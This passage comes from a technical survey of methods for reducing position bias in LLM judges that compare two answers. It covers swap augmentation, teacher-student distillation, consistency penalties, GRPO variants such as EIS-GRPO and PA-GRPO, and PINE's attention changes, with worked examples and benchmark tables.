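Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but consistency rose clearly only on LLMBar. On HHH-Alignment it fell, with 7 fewer of the 221 pairs judged consistently. Average consistency across the benchmarks, weighted by number of pairs, rose from about 88.7% to 89.0%. Park and colleagues likewise conclude that swapping improved accuracy without significantly improving positional agreement.

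On LLMBar, the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders fell by about 3 points. Removing order bias alone could not have corrected those pairs, so the swapped copies must also have improved the judge's content preference. They may have done this just by adding training data.

The choice of training pairs had a larger effect on consistency. Across the three benchmarks, the untrained model was consistent on 64.9% of pairs. Fine-tuning on the existing preference data raised this to 79.5%, and adding the 8,504 difficult pairs raised it to 89.0%. When Park and colleagues left out the difficult pairs that contained deliberately inserted errors, consistency on MT-Bench fell from 88.4% to 80.7%, even though the training data still included swapped copies.

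The difference from JudgeLM may reflect the amount of training data. With 3,500 examples, order-swapped copies correct chance imbalances and add useful training, whereas a judge trained on more than 250,000 examples has already seen many similar pairs in each order. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also used different base models and test pairs.

Training on swapped comparisons at least does not discard verdicts, as declaring ties does. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) found that declaring a tie on disagreement lowered accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs by 3 to 13 points because it discarded correct verdicts. That test used four other judges, so the figures are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' results. Their judge trained on swapped comparisons still changed its verdict on 8% of LLMBar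 pairs when the order was reversed.

### Why separate copies only encourage invariance

Swap augmentation trains the judge on both orders of a comparison, but as Xu and colleagues point out, nothing in the training explicitly links the two copies. The loss measures whether each verdict is correct, without comparing the two verdicts.

A judge can therefore lower its loss by becoming less consistent. Suppose one judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.62 in both orders, for a total loss of 0.96 over the two copies. Another judge gives the same answer 0.99 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The second judge changes its verdict after the swap, but its total loss is only 0.81. Compared with the first judge, its loss is lower in one order by more than it is higher in the other.

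Perfect training would remove the conflict, because a judge that gives every correct verdict a probability of 1 is also consistent. Real judges fall short of this on some pairs, and even a judge that fits the training pairs perfectly may be inconsistent on new ones.

### Distilling the two-order average

One way to link the orders is to give them the same target probability. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, have a large teacher model judge each pair in both orders. Swap-and-average then gives a probability t that candidate a is better. A smaller student model learns to produce t from one order, whichever it sees. If q is the student's probability for a, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the target:

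KL = t ln(t / q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) / (1 − q))

Training averages this loss over pairs and orders. The loss is zero only when q = t, so a student with zero loss assigns the same probability to a in both positions. For the pair with s = 0.5 and b = 1.2, t is 0.589, and a student that copied the teacher's separate probabilities for the two orders would have an average loss of 0.16. The method needs no human labels, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes about content.

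Liusie and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries from SummEval. The teacher was FlanT5-11B, and the best student was DeBERTa-large, which has 330 million parameters. They also tried a constant correction to the teacher's label probabilities, like the one described earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with order sensitivity in brackets. Order sensitivity is zero when the probabilities are the same in every order and rises as they differ more.

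| Quality judged | Teacher, one order | Teacher, one order with correction | Teacher, both orders averaged | Student, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 61.6 (0.42) | 67.2 (0.16) | 68.9 (0) | 65.1 (0.04) |
| Factual consistency | 70.5 (0.38) | 77.8 (0.14) | 79.7 (0) | 71.5 (0.04) |
| Fluency | 55.6 (0.44) | 58.9 (0.16) | 61.4 (0) | 64.9 (0.03) |
| Relevance | 62.8 (0.39) | 64.8 (0.15) | 67.0 (0) | 63.2 (0.03) |

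The student was about 90% less sensitive to order than the teacher. Its accuracy averaged 66.2% across the four qualities, compared with 62.6% for the teacher using a single order and 69.3% for the teacher averaged over both orders, so it kept about half of the accuracy gain from averaging. Its accuracy ranged from 8.2 points below the averaged teacher on factual consistency to 3.5 points above it on fluency.

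The constant correction was slightly more accurate than the student, averaging 67.2%, and didn't require training a new model. But its verdicts were more sensitive to order, and it still needed the 11-billion-parameter teacher for every verdict. The student is the better choice when cost or stability matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

The student's architecture may account for part of its low sensitivity to order. DeBERTa is an encoder with no causal mask, so each token can attend to text on both sides. Training a comparable student on the teacher's one-order judgments would have separated the effect of the averaged target from that of the architecture, but Liusie and colleagues did not do this.

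A small student can also fail to learn the task. On RACE++, a reading test with four options per question, the averaged teacher scored 68.3%, while the distilled DeBERTa-large scored 47.9%. The smaller DeBERTa-base had an order sensitivity of just 0.05 but scored 26.9%, close to chance.

For such tasks, Liusie and colleagues gave the student one verdict sampled from the teacher and trained it to correct that verdict. DeBERTa-large then reached 68.1%, almost the same as averaging the teacher over all 24 orders. The method needs only one teacher call plus a small model. The student's order sensitivity was 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the teacher in one order, but much of the order effect remained. The sampled verdict depends on the order in which the options were shown to the teacher, so the student's output can depend on that order too. On the summary pairs, where the plain student already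 did well, the extra verdict made little difference for DeBERTa-large.

Distillation also works when the teacher returns only verdicts. The developer samples verdicts repeatedly, choosing a random order each time, and then trains the student on their frequencies. Accuracy on RACE++ stopped improving at about 32 samples per question, and pairs should need fewer because they have only two options. For coherence, about 2,000 training pairs were enough, while the RACE++ student needed about 30,000 questions.

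This sampling method is closely related to swap augmentation. If the teacher judges each pair once in a random order, and the developer attaches that verdict to both the original and swapped copies, the expected target in either order is the teacher's two-order average. Swap augmentation is therefore a one-sample version of distillation, with much noisier targets. Without the swapped copy, the student sees each pair only in the order the teacher judged it, and the expected target includes the teacher's order bias.

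### A direct penalty on disagreement

A developer could also penalise the difference between the judge's own outputs. Let q₁ and q₂ be its probabilities for the better answer in first and second place. The loss becomes

L = −ln q₁ − ln q₂ + λ(q₁ − q₂)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the inconsistent judge had a loss of 0.81 and the consistent one 0.95. The penalty adds 0.29λ to the former and nothing to the latter, so the consistent judge has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.48. Other measures of divergence would work in a similar way.

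This approach needs no averaged teacher, and the penalty needs no labels, so training could also use unlabelled pairs. Both orders of a pair must be in the same training step. The penalty cannot be the only loss, because a judge that gives 0.5 to every pair has zero penalty. Even with labels, a large λ can lower a correct, confident probability in one order instead of raising the low probability in the other.

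Liusie and colleagues measure the divergence between orders when they evaluate their models but do not train the models to reduce it. JudgeLM and OffsetBias do not use a penalty for this divergence either, so their results do not show how much one would help or reduce accuracy. *J1* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward consistent verdicts.

### Consistency on unfamiliar material

Consistency learned on one task may not carry over to another. FlanT5-11B had an order sensitivity of only 0.10 on RACE++ but 0.38 to 0.44 when it compared summaries. Liusie and colleagues suggest that its earlier fine-tuning, which included multiple-choice exams, taught it to ignore the order of exam options. They trained and tested each student on the same kind of material, so the students' low sensitivity does not show how they would behave on other material.

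Small changes to the prompt can also increase position bias. JudgeLM's 7B baseline, trained without swapping or reference answers, had a gap of 13.11 points between the two slots. When Zhu and colleagues added reference answers only at test time, the gap grew to 26.63 points and consistency fell to 67.75%.

The 33B judge trained with the full set of methods was more stable, but its order bias still changed with the input. With an ordinary reference answer, it showed almost no preference for either slot. When Zhu and colleagues hid the reference in a 400-word paragraph, the judge favored the second slot by 5.04 points, and consistency fell from 92.4% to 89.0%. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to measure order bias again, even if the judge showed little before.

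Judges can also do worse on answers from newer models. Singh and colleagues trained judges on pairs of maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They trained each of three base models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. Consistent accuracy was lower on the newer answers for all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Both order effects and ordinary mistakes lower this measure, so the decline does not show that the judges became more order-sensitive. Training on the newer answers instead improved consistent accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with the smallest gains under supervised fine-tuning alone.

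## Reinforcement learning that scores both orders together

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the judge writes its own explanations and verdicts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. This suits pairwise judging because a simple rule can check each verdict against the known better answer. The rule can also compare the verdicts from the two orders of a pair, so the reward can depend on both together, which isn't possible when each order is a separate training example.

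### GRPO and the judge that always answers "A"

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs, and a rule gives output i a reward Rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The output's advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Two safeguards keep each step small: a limit on how much credit one update can take for changing a probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

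When a developer trains on both orders of a pair, GRPO treats them as two unrelated prompts and forms a group for each. Suppose a is the better answer and the judge always answers "A", the label for whichever answer comes first. All 16 verdicts sampled for a prompt are right when a comes first and wrong when b does. Every reward equals its group's mean, so every advantage is zero, and neither group provides a signal to correct the judge even though it is wrong half the time.

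A baseline shared by both orders restores the training signal. The 32 rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training encourages "A" when a comes first and discourages it when b comes first.

| | a first | b first |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled verdicts | 16 × "A", all right | 16 × "A", all wrong |
| Reward for each | 1 | 0 |
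| Advantage with separate baselines | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage with a shared baseline | +1 | −1 |
| Reward after a penalty of 1 for disagreement | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage with a shared baseline and the penalty | +1 | −1 |

Rewarding consistency does not change the advantages here. The judge picks a in one order and b in the other in every sample, so every sample gets the same penalty for disagreement. This lowers the mean reward by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With separate baselines, the advantages remain zero. A consistency reward can affect training only if some samples agree across orders and others do not.

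### How EIS-GRPO and PA-GRPO link the orders

Xu and colleagues developed Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO) to train their judge, J4R. It adds a shared advantage to the ordinary one:

A = (R − R̄_both) / σ_both + (R − R̄_order) / σ_order

The first term compares an output with all outputs for the pair, and the second compares it only with outputs from the same order. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 outputs in each order. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with 0.5 added if the output followed the required format and subtracted if it didn't.

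The two terms have different effects when the judge is right in some samples and wrong in others. Suppose it is right in 12 of 16 samples when a comes first but in only 4 of 16 when b comes first, and all outputs are well formatted.

| Output | Samples | Per-order advantage | Shared advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first, right | 12 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| a first, wrong | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
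| b first, right | 4 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| b first, wrong | 12 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The per-order term gives the most weight to rare outcomes, such as a correct verdict in the order where the judge usually fails. The shared term gives all correct verdicts the same weight and still works when every sample in an order has the same reward.

The update must use each output's probability under the prompt that produced it. An explanation ending in "B" may be right when b comes first and wrong when a comes first, so applying its reward to the other prompt would teach the judge a wrong verdict. Xu and colleagues point out that NoisyRollout, a related method for models that process images, does not condition its updates on the altered input.

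Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO), by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, uses only the shared advantage but adds a consistency reward:

r = r_correct + r_format + r_length + λ r_consistency

A = (r − r̄_both) / σ_both

The correctness reward is +1 or −1, and the format and length rewards are at most 0.3 and 0.1 in size. For the consistency reward, the method pairs each sample in one order with the same-numbered sample in the other. Both samples in a pair get +1 if they pick the same candidate and −1 if they do not. The default weight λ is 1. If all the rewards for a pair are nearly equal, the method sets the advantages to zero to avoid amplifying noise.

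A third approach, from *J1*, gives a reward of 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. The table compares the rewards for correctness and consistency and omits those for format and length.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Correctness only, as in EIS-GRPO | PA-GRPO with λ = 1 | J1's consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
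| Both wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

PA-GRPO gives two wrong verdicts a higher total reward than one right and one wrong. This could teach a judge to repeat its mistakes if the consistency reward carries too much weight. Let p be the judge's chance of being right in the other order. A right verdict in the current order then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

2 + 2λ(2p − 1)

With λ = 1, the difference is 4p, which is never negative. With λ = 2, it is 8p − 2, so a judge that is right less than a quarter of the time in the other order has a higher expected reward if it is wrong in both. The default, λ = 1, is therefore the largest weight at which a wrong verdict never has the higher expected reward.

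J1's consistency reward does not reward a judge for making the same mistake in both orders. Used alone, however, it gives a judge that always answers "A" zero reward every time, so training cannot update the judge, even with a shared baseline.

### What EIS-GRPO changed in J4R

Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B, a model already trained as a judge. They made 10,000 training pairs by sampling solutions to maths and logical-reading questions from three models and matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. They compared EIS-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several forms of GRPO on these pairs.

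They tested the judges on the 350 JudgeBench pairs and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs covering maths, multi-step reasoning, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. The table gives percentages. The accuracy columns come from the identity given earlier, which assumes every output is a valid verdict for one of the two candidates.

| Training | Relative training time | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: consistency | JudgeBench: order-averaged accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: order-averaged accuracy |
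|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | – | 49.14 | 68.86 | 64.7 | 37.69 | 68.58 | 53.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 42.86 | 62.86 | 61.4 | 32.97 | 57.11 | 54.4 |
| DPO | – | 46.57 | 68.29 | 62.4 | 38.84 | 69.66 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 1 | 52.00 | 73.43 | 65.3 | 41.34 | 75.52 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, both orders, 16 samples each | 1 | 51.14 | 76.00 | 63.1 | 38.84 | 71.61 | 53.0 |
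| GRPO, both orders, 32 samples each | 2 | 51.71 | 77.71 | 62.9 | 42.01 | 77.95 | 53.0 |
| Shared advantage only | 1 | 49.14 | 69.43 | 64.4 | 37.96 | 68.58 | 53.7 |
| EIS-GRPO | 1 | 56.86 | 81.14 | 66.3 | 45.04 | 80.51 | 54.8 |

EIS-GRPO had the highest consistency and consistent accuracy on both benchmarks. It cut the number of JudgeBench pairs on which the verdict flipped from 109 to 66. The closest alternative was ordinary GRPO trained on both orders for twice as long, whose consistency was 3.4 points lower on JudgeBench and 2.6 points lower on ReasoningJudgeBench.

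Three of the runs show the effect of the advantage most clearly because each sampled 16 outputs per order and trained for the same time. On JudgeBench, consistency was 76.00% with the per-order advantage alone, 69.43% with the shared advantage alone and 81.14% with both. The pattern was the same on ReasoningJudgeBench, at 71.61%, 68.58% and 80.51%.

Order-averaged accuracy on JudgeBench rose much less, from about 64.7% to 66.3%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of either figure. The judge gave consistent verdicts on 43 more pairs, with 27 more correct in both orders and 16 more wrong in both. Most of the rise in consistent accuracy therefore came from making verdicts agree across orders.

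On ReasoningJudgeBench, all eight accuracies fall between 53.0% and 54.8%, slightly above chance. The judge trained with EIS-GRPO picked the same answer in both orders on four fifths of the pairs, but it was wrong in both orders on 35% of all pairs.

These estimates could be off because the identity treats invalid outputs as ordinary flips. The starting judge had no training with J4R's format reward, so it may have produced more invalid outputs. If so, its true accuracy was lower than 64.7%, and EIS-GRPO improved accuracy by more than the table suggests.

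The trained judge reaches about 66.3% accuracy with one call in a random order. Running the starting judge in both orders and settling disagreements with a coin toss would give an expected accuracy of 64.7% from two calls. The trained judge still changes its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order is swapped. Its outputs also became nearly 50% longer during training, which offsets part of the saving from making one call instead of two.

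EIS-GRPO needs enough samples to work well. With 8 outputs per order, it reached 74.92% consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench, no better than GRPO with balanced labels and 32 outputs per prompt. Increasing the outputs per order from 16 to 32 brought no further gain.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did worse than the starting judge on JudgeBench, although both used balanced labels. They learned from judgments written by Llama-3.1-70B. When this teacher was always right or always wrong on a pair, Xu and colleagues trained the student to give a verdict without an explanation. They suggest that the teacher's style differed too much from the student's and that the teacher was a weak judge of reasoning. The result does not rule out supervised training on better judgments.

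EIS-GRPO also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not already been trained as a judge. Its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 57.8% to 73.6%, and its consistent accuracy rose from 30.2% to 41.6%. OpenAI's o1, a more capable reasoning model from 2024, did better without this training, with 87.5% consistency and 73.1% consistent accuracy on the same pairs.

### PA-GRPO compared with ordinary GRPO

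Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They evaluated the judges on four sets of pairs. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary GRPO and then for PA-GRPO, in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 80.6 → 88.0 | 65.4 → 71.7 |
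| | JudgeBench | 56.1 → 58.3 | 28.2 → 32.4 |
| | PreferenceBench | 85.1 → 87.2 | 76.3 → 79.8 |
| | RewardBench | 76.9 → 82.7 | 61.5 → 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 82.5 → 86.4 | 69.3 → 72.0 |
| | JudgeBench | 62.6 → 70.0 | 34.8 → 45.3 |
| | PreferenceBench | 77.3 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 83.7 |
| | RewardBench | 86.7 → 88.9 | 80.2 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | 90.6 → 91.6 | 73.7 → 74.8 |
| | JudgeBench | 74.2 → 75.2 | 45.1 → 43.4 |
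| | PreferenceBench | 90.3 → 92.1 | 83.3 → 86.2 |
| | RewardBench | 91.4 → 92.1 | 83.9 → 86.6 |

Consistency rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5 for Qwen3-8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-32B because ordinary GRPO had already made it fairly consistent.

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, GRPO raised consistency from 25.2% to 80.6%, and PA-GRPO added 7.4 points. The first gain seems to overstate the effect of training, because the untrained model answered without written reasoning. A developer who already trains with GRPO should expect a moderate gain from scoring both orders together.

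Accuracy fell in some cases. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B's consistent accuracy fell by 1.7 points and its reported accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.4%, even though it became slightly more consistent. On RewardBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.4%. Llama-3.1-8B became 5.8 points more consistent on RewardBench, but only 0.8 points of this gain came from pairs it judged correctly. The other 5.0 points came from pairs it now got wrong in both orders.

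PIF, a supervised method that trains the model on both correct answers and constructed wrong ones, was sometimes competitive with PA-GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 84.6% consistency on MT-Bench and narrowly beat PA-GRPO on JudgeBench, at 59.2%. But on PreferenceBench its consistency was only 37.1%, compared with 87.2% for PA-GRPO. Three methods that correct the untrained Llama model at inference reached 42.1% to 59.4% on MT-Bench, well below any of the trained versions.

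In an ablation on Llama-3.1-8B, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also added the two parts of PA-GRPO separately to ordinary GRPO. The "shared advantage" version replaces the separate baselines with a shared one. Each cell gives consistency, then consistent accuracy, in per cent, and the averages are calculated from the four benchmarks.

| Method | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench | Average |
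|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.6 / 65.4 | 56.1 / 28.2 | 85.1 / 76.3 | 76.9 / 61.5 | 74.7 / 57.9 |
| Consistency reward | 83.1 / 66.5 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 85.9 / 76.9 | 79.0 / 61.9 | 76.1 / 58.6 |
| Shared advantage | 84.2 / 67.8 | 55.4 / 30.5 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 76.2 / 59.3 |
| Both (PA-GRPO) | 88.0 / 71.7 | 58.3 / 32.4 | 87.2 / 79.8 | 82.7 / 62.3 | 79.1 / 61.6 |

Each part alone raised average consistency by about 1.5 points, while the combination raised it by 4.4. One reason may be that a consistency reward adds noise when each order has its own baseline. Suppose the judge is right in all 16 samples with a first, but in only 8 of 16 with b first. Each correct verdict with a first then gets a reward of 2 or 0, depending on whether the sample it is paired with happened to be right. With separate baselines, half of these verdicts get an advantage of +1 and half get −1, although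 all 16 are the same correct verdict. With a shared baseline, the advantages are about +0.9 and −0.3, so these verdicts are encouraged on average and the random difference between them is smaller.

Changing the weight of the consistency reward, λ, had a limited effect. On MT-Bench, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased consistency from 86.4% to 88.6% but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%. Consistent accuracy was highest at the default of 1 on all four sets of pairs.

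### Rewarding correct verdicts in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 synthetic answer pairs. For ordinary chat requests, the worse answer was a model's response to an altered version of the request, and for maths questions it was a solution with the wrong result. One judge saw each pair in a single random order, another saw both orders in the same batch, and a third was rewarded for being right in both orders.

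They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The accuracy below is the mean of the two accuracies they report, one for each order. All figures are percentages.

| Training | PPE: consistent accuracy | PPE: changed verdicts | PPE: accuracy | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: changed verdicts | JudgeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
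| None | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 54.9 |
| One order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 53.9 |
| Both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
| Consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders did not reduce the share of changed verdicts. The consistency reward reduced it by 8.1 points, or about a fifth, while accuracy fell by half a point. As in J4R, the judge became more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

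The JudgeBench results are less certain. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Under the GRPO formula above, this should make no difference, because if all correct verdicts earn one value and all wrong ones another, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever the two values are. Yet consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, and accuracy on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs, fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. Unless the change also affected how training scored invalid outputs, these differences roughly show how much results vary between runs.

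By that measure, the consistency reward's 3.4-point gain in consistent accuracy on JudgeBench could be chance. J4R's 4.9-point lead over balanced GRPO on the same benchmark is somewhat larger, and its 3.7-point lead on the 1,483 pairs of ReasoningJudgeBench is stronger evidence.

The JudgeBench results also suggest that the remaining bias can change direction. The untrained judge was 25.1 points more accurate in the benchmark's original order than in the swapped one. After training on both orders, the gap fell to 11.7 points. With the consistency reward, the judge was 12.3 points more accurate in the swapped order. A correction measured before training could therefore make the judge's bias worse if applied afterwards.

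Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each answer in a separate prompt, giving it a reward of 1 when the better answer got the higher score. This 8B judge was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs, about 10 and 12 points above the consistent accuracy of the best pairwise version. It gave both answers the same score in 9.4% and 8.0% of pairs, respectively. For a small judge, separate scoring worked better than rewarding consistency, but it requires two calls per pair. With 70B judges, separate scoring beat pairwise judging by only 3.8 points on PPE Correctness and tied with it on JudgeBench, although that pairwise judge was trained without the consistency reward.

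### Whether a shared advantage is enough

The J4R and PA-GRPO results for the shared advantage appear to conflict. In J4R, using it alone left consistent accuracy on JudgeBench the same as the starting judge's and raised the number of consistent pairs by only two out of 350. In PA-GRPO's ablation, it improved average consistency by 1.5 points over ordinary GRPO.

The conflict is smaller on JudgeBench, which both groups used. Adding the shared advantage to PA-GRPO's baseline lowered consistency there from 56.1% to 55.4%, although consistent accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Consistency rose on the other three benchmarks by at most 3.6 points, and variation between runs may explain part of these gains.

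The starting models also differed. CompassJudger-7B already gave the same verdict in both orders on 69% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 35% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B used in PA-GRPO. A judge that strongly favours one slot produces more groups in which all verdicts are right or all are wrong, which are the groups where a shared baseline helps. The training data and rewards differed too, so the results do not show which difference mattered.

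Xu and colleagues explain their result with an example in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other. The best outputs in the harder order score 1.0, close to the average of 0.81 over both orders. Their shared advantage is therefore only 0.29, compared with 1.73 when calculated within their own group, so training hardly reinforces them. However, J4R's rewards can only be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5. If outputs are well formatted, a correct verdict gets the same reward in either order, as in the 12-and-4 example above, where a correct verdict in the harder order has a shared advantage of 1. The problem is therefore real but milder than in their example.

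The mathematics of GRPO also gives a reason to expect only a modest benefit. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the rewards changes how much the update varies but not the direction of the average update, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the update's size.

Suppose a judge writes only a letter and answers "A" with probability 0.95 in both orders. In the order where "A" is wrong, all 16 samples are wrong in 44% of groups, and a separate baseline gives no update for them. In the remaining groups, the rare correct answers get a large weight, with an advantage of 3.9 if there is only one. Averaged over all groups, the update to the log-odds of "A", before the learning rate, is about −0.16 with a separate baseline and −0.09 with a shared one. The shared baseline's update is steadier but weaker. EIS-GRPO's sum keeps both the steady signal and the extra weight on rare correct answers.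 The weaker update does not explain why the judge trained with the shared advantage alone hardly changed, since it should slow learning without stopping it.

There is similar evidence from other tasks. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions whose accompanying documents or worked examples could appear in any order. Their method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), samples one output for each of eight orders. It combines two differences: the output's reward minus the mean reward over the eight orders, and that mean minus the mean reward of the whole training batch.

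With the first difference alone, which amounts to a baseline shared across orders, Llama-3.2-3B was more accurate on all five datasets than after supervised fine-tuning, but less consistent on four. With both differences, consistency rose on all five, by 0.1 to 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues gave the two differences equal weight, so the mean over the eight orders cancels out, leaving half the gap between the output's reward and the batch mean. With these settings, DGAO therefore has no separate reward for agreement. None of the tasks involved judging pairs, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

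A developer should therefore not rely on the shared advantage alone. Adding the per-order advantage worked in J4R, and adding a consistency reward worked in PA-GRPO. No published ablation tests all three together.

### Losses on chat material

J4R's training also made the judge worse on some ordinary chat comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested it on the HHH-Alignment set described earlier, LFQA (long answers to questions), and InstruSum (summaries written to specific instructions).

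| Starting model | HHH (%) | LFQA (%) | InstruSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B | 83.26 → 77.83 | 70.00 → 67.69 | 64.23 → 66.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.40 → 76.47 | 50.77 → 62.69 | 51.82 → 60.83 |

CompassJudger-7B lost 5.4 points on HHH and 2.3 on LFQA, while the weaker Qwen model improved on all three. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to specialisation, since the training pairs covered only maths and logical reading. This is plausible, but they did not include a judge trained on the same pairs with ordinary GRPO, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of EIS-GRPO. A developer who already has a good chat judge would need to add chat pairs to the training data and check that the judge still performs well on them.

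## Changing attention and positions at inference

Training makes a judge less sensitive to order, but every trained pairwise judge described so far still changes some verdicts when the answers are swapped. A developer who can modify a model's attention calculation can, without further training, change the mask and the positions so that it is mathematically impossible for the order of the answers to affect the output.

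### What exact invariance requires

Order enters a language model only through the causal mask and the position encoding, so guaranteeing that answer order does not affect the judge's output requires a condition on each. Answer order must not change which tokens each token can attend to, or the positions used to compute attention scores. Both conditions must hold in every layer and in each of its heads, which are parallel attention calculations with their own projections. If a single head used ordinary positions, its output would differ between the two orders, and the difference would affect the input to every later layer.

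Meeting only one condition can make position bias worse. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the two answers but kept ordinary positions, then tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The unmodified judge had scored 80.3% with the better answer first and 66.0% with it second. After the change, it scored 43.7% and 66.7%, so the gap between orders grew from 14.3 to 23.0 points and the judge now favored the second answer. For Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.6 points without changing direction.

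In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) had more success with partial changes on multiple-choice questions. Changing only the attention mask reduced variation between orders much more than changing only the positions, although the effect differed between models.

A developer can make an unmodified judge exactly order-invariant simply by sorting the two answers alphabetically before every call. The judge then receives the same prompt whichever way the pair arrives, so its verdict cannot depend on the original order. But a judge that favours the first slot will now favour whichever answer comes first alphabetically. If alphabetical order is unrelated to quality, the judge's expected accuracy equals its average accuracy over the two orders, which is also the expected accuracy of a single judgment in random order. A change to the attention calculation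 is worth the effort only if it gives higher accuracy than this.

### PINE on two short answers

Wang and colleagues presented PINE, short for position-invariant inference, at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method lets the answers attend to each other and reassigns their positions for each attending token.

Suppose the question takes up positions 1 to 4, answer a is "Paris, France", answer b is "I think Lyon", and each word is one token. The token at position 10 produces the verdict. In ordinary inference, when a comes first, the words of b attend to the words of a, but not the reverse.

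PINE lets every word in one answer attend to every word in the other, so "Paris" attends to all three words of b, and "Lyon" attends to both words of a. Within each answer, a word still attends only to itself and earlier words, which preserves word order. The question's tokens attend as usual, and the verdict token attends to everything.

The positions then need to change too, because in training a token always comes after the other tokens it attends to. PINE keeps this pattern by placing an answer last when its own words attend. When "Paris" in a attends, b has positions 5 to 7 and a has positions 8 and 9. When "Lyon" in b attends, a has positions 5 and 6 and b has positions 7 to 9.

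The verdict token belongs to neither answer, so PINE calculates an importance score for each answer and places the one with the higher score nearer to the verdict. For attending token i and answer D, the score is

score(i, D) = (1 / |D|) Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over the tokens j in D

where |D| is the number of tokens in D and wᵢⱼ is the attention weight calculated without position encoding. If the weights are 0.14 and 0.10 for the words of a, its score is 0.12. If they are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.14 for the words of b, its score is 0.09, so a goes nearer.

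Without the division by length, b would have won by 0.27 to 0.24. In pilot experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the plain sum replaced position bias with length bias, and that the largest weight was noticeably less accurate than the mean.

| Attending token | Attends to | Positions of a | Positions of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a | question, all of b, a up to itself | 8–9 | 5–7 |
| In b | question, all of a, b up to itself | 5–6 | 7–9 |
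| Verdict, if a scores higher | everything | 8–9 | 5–7 |
| Verdict, if b scores higher | everything | 5–6 | 7–9 |

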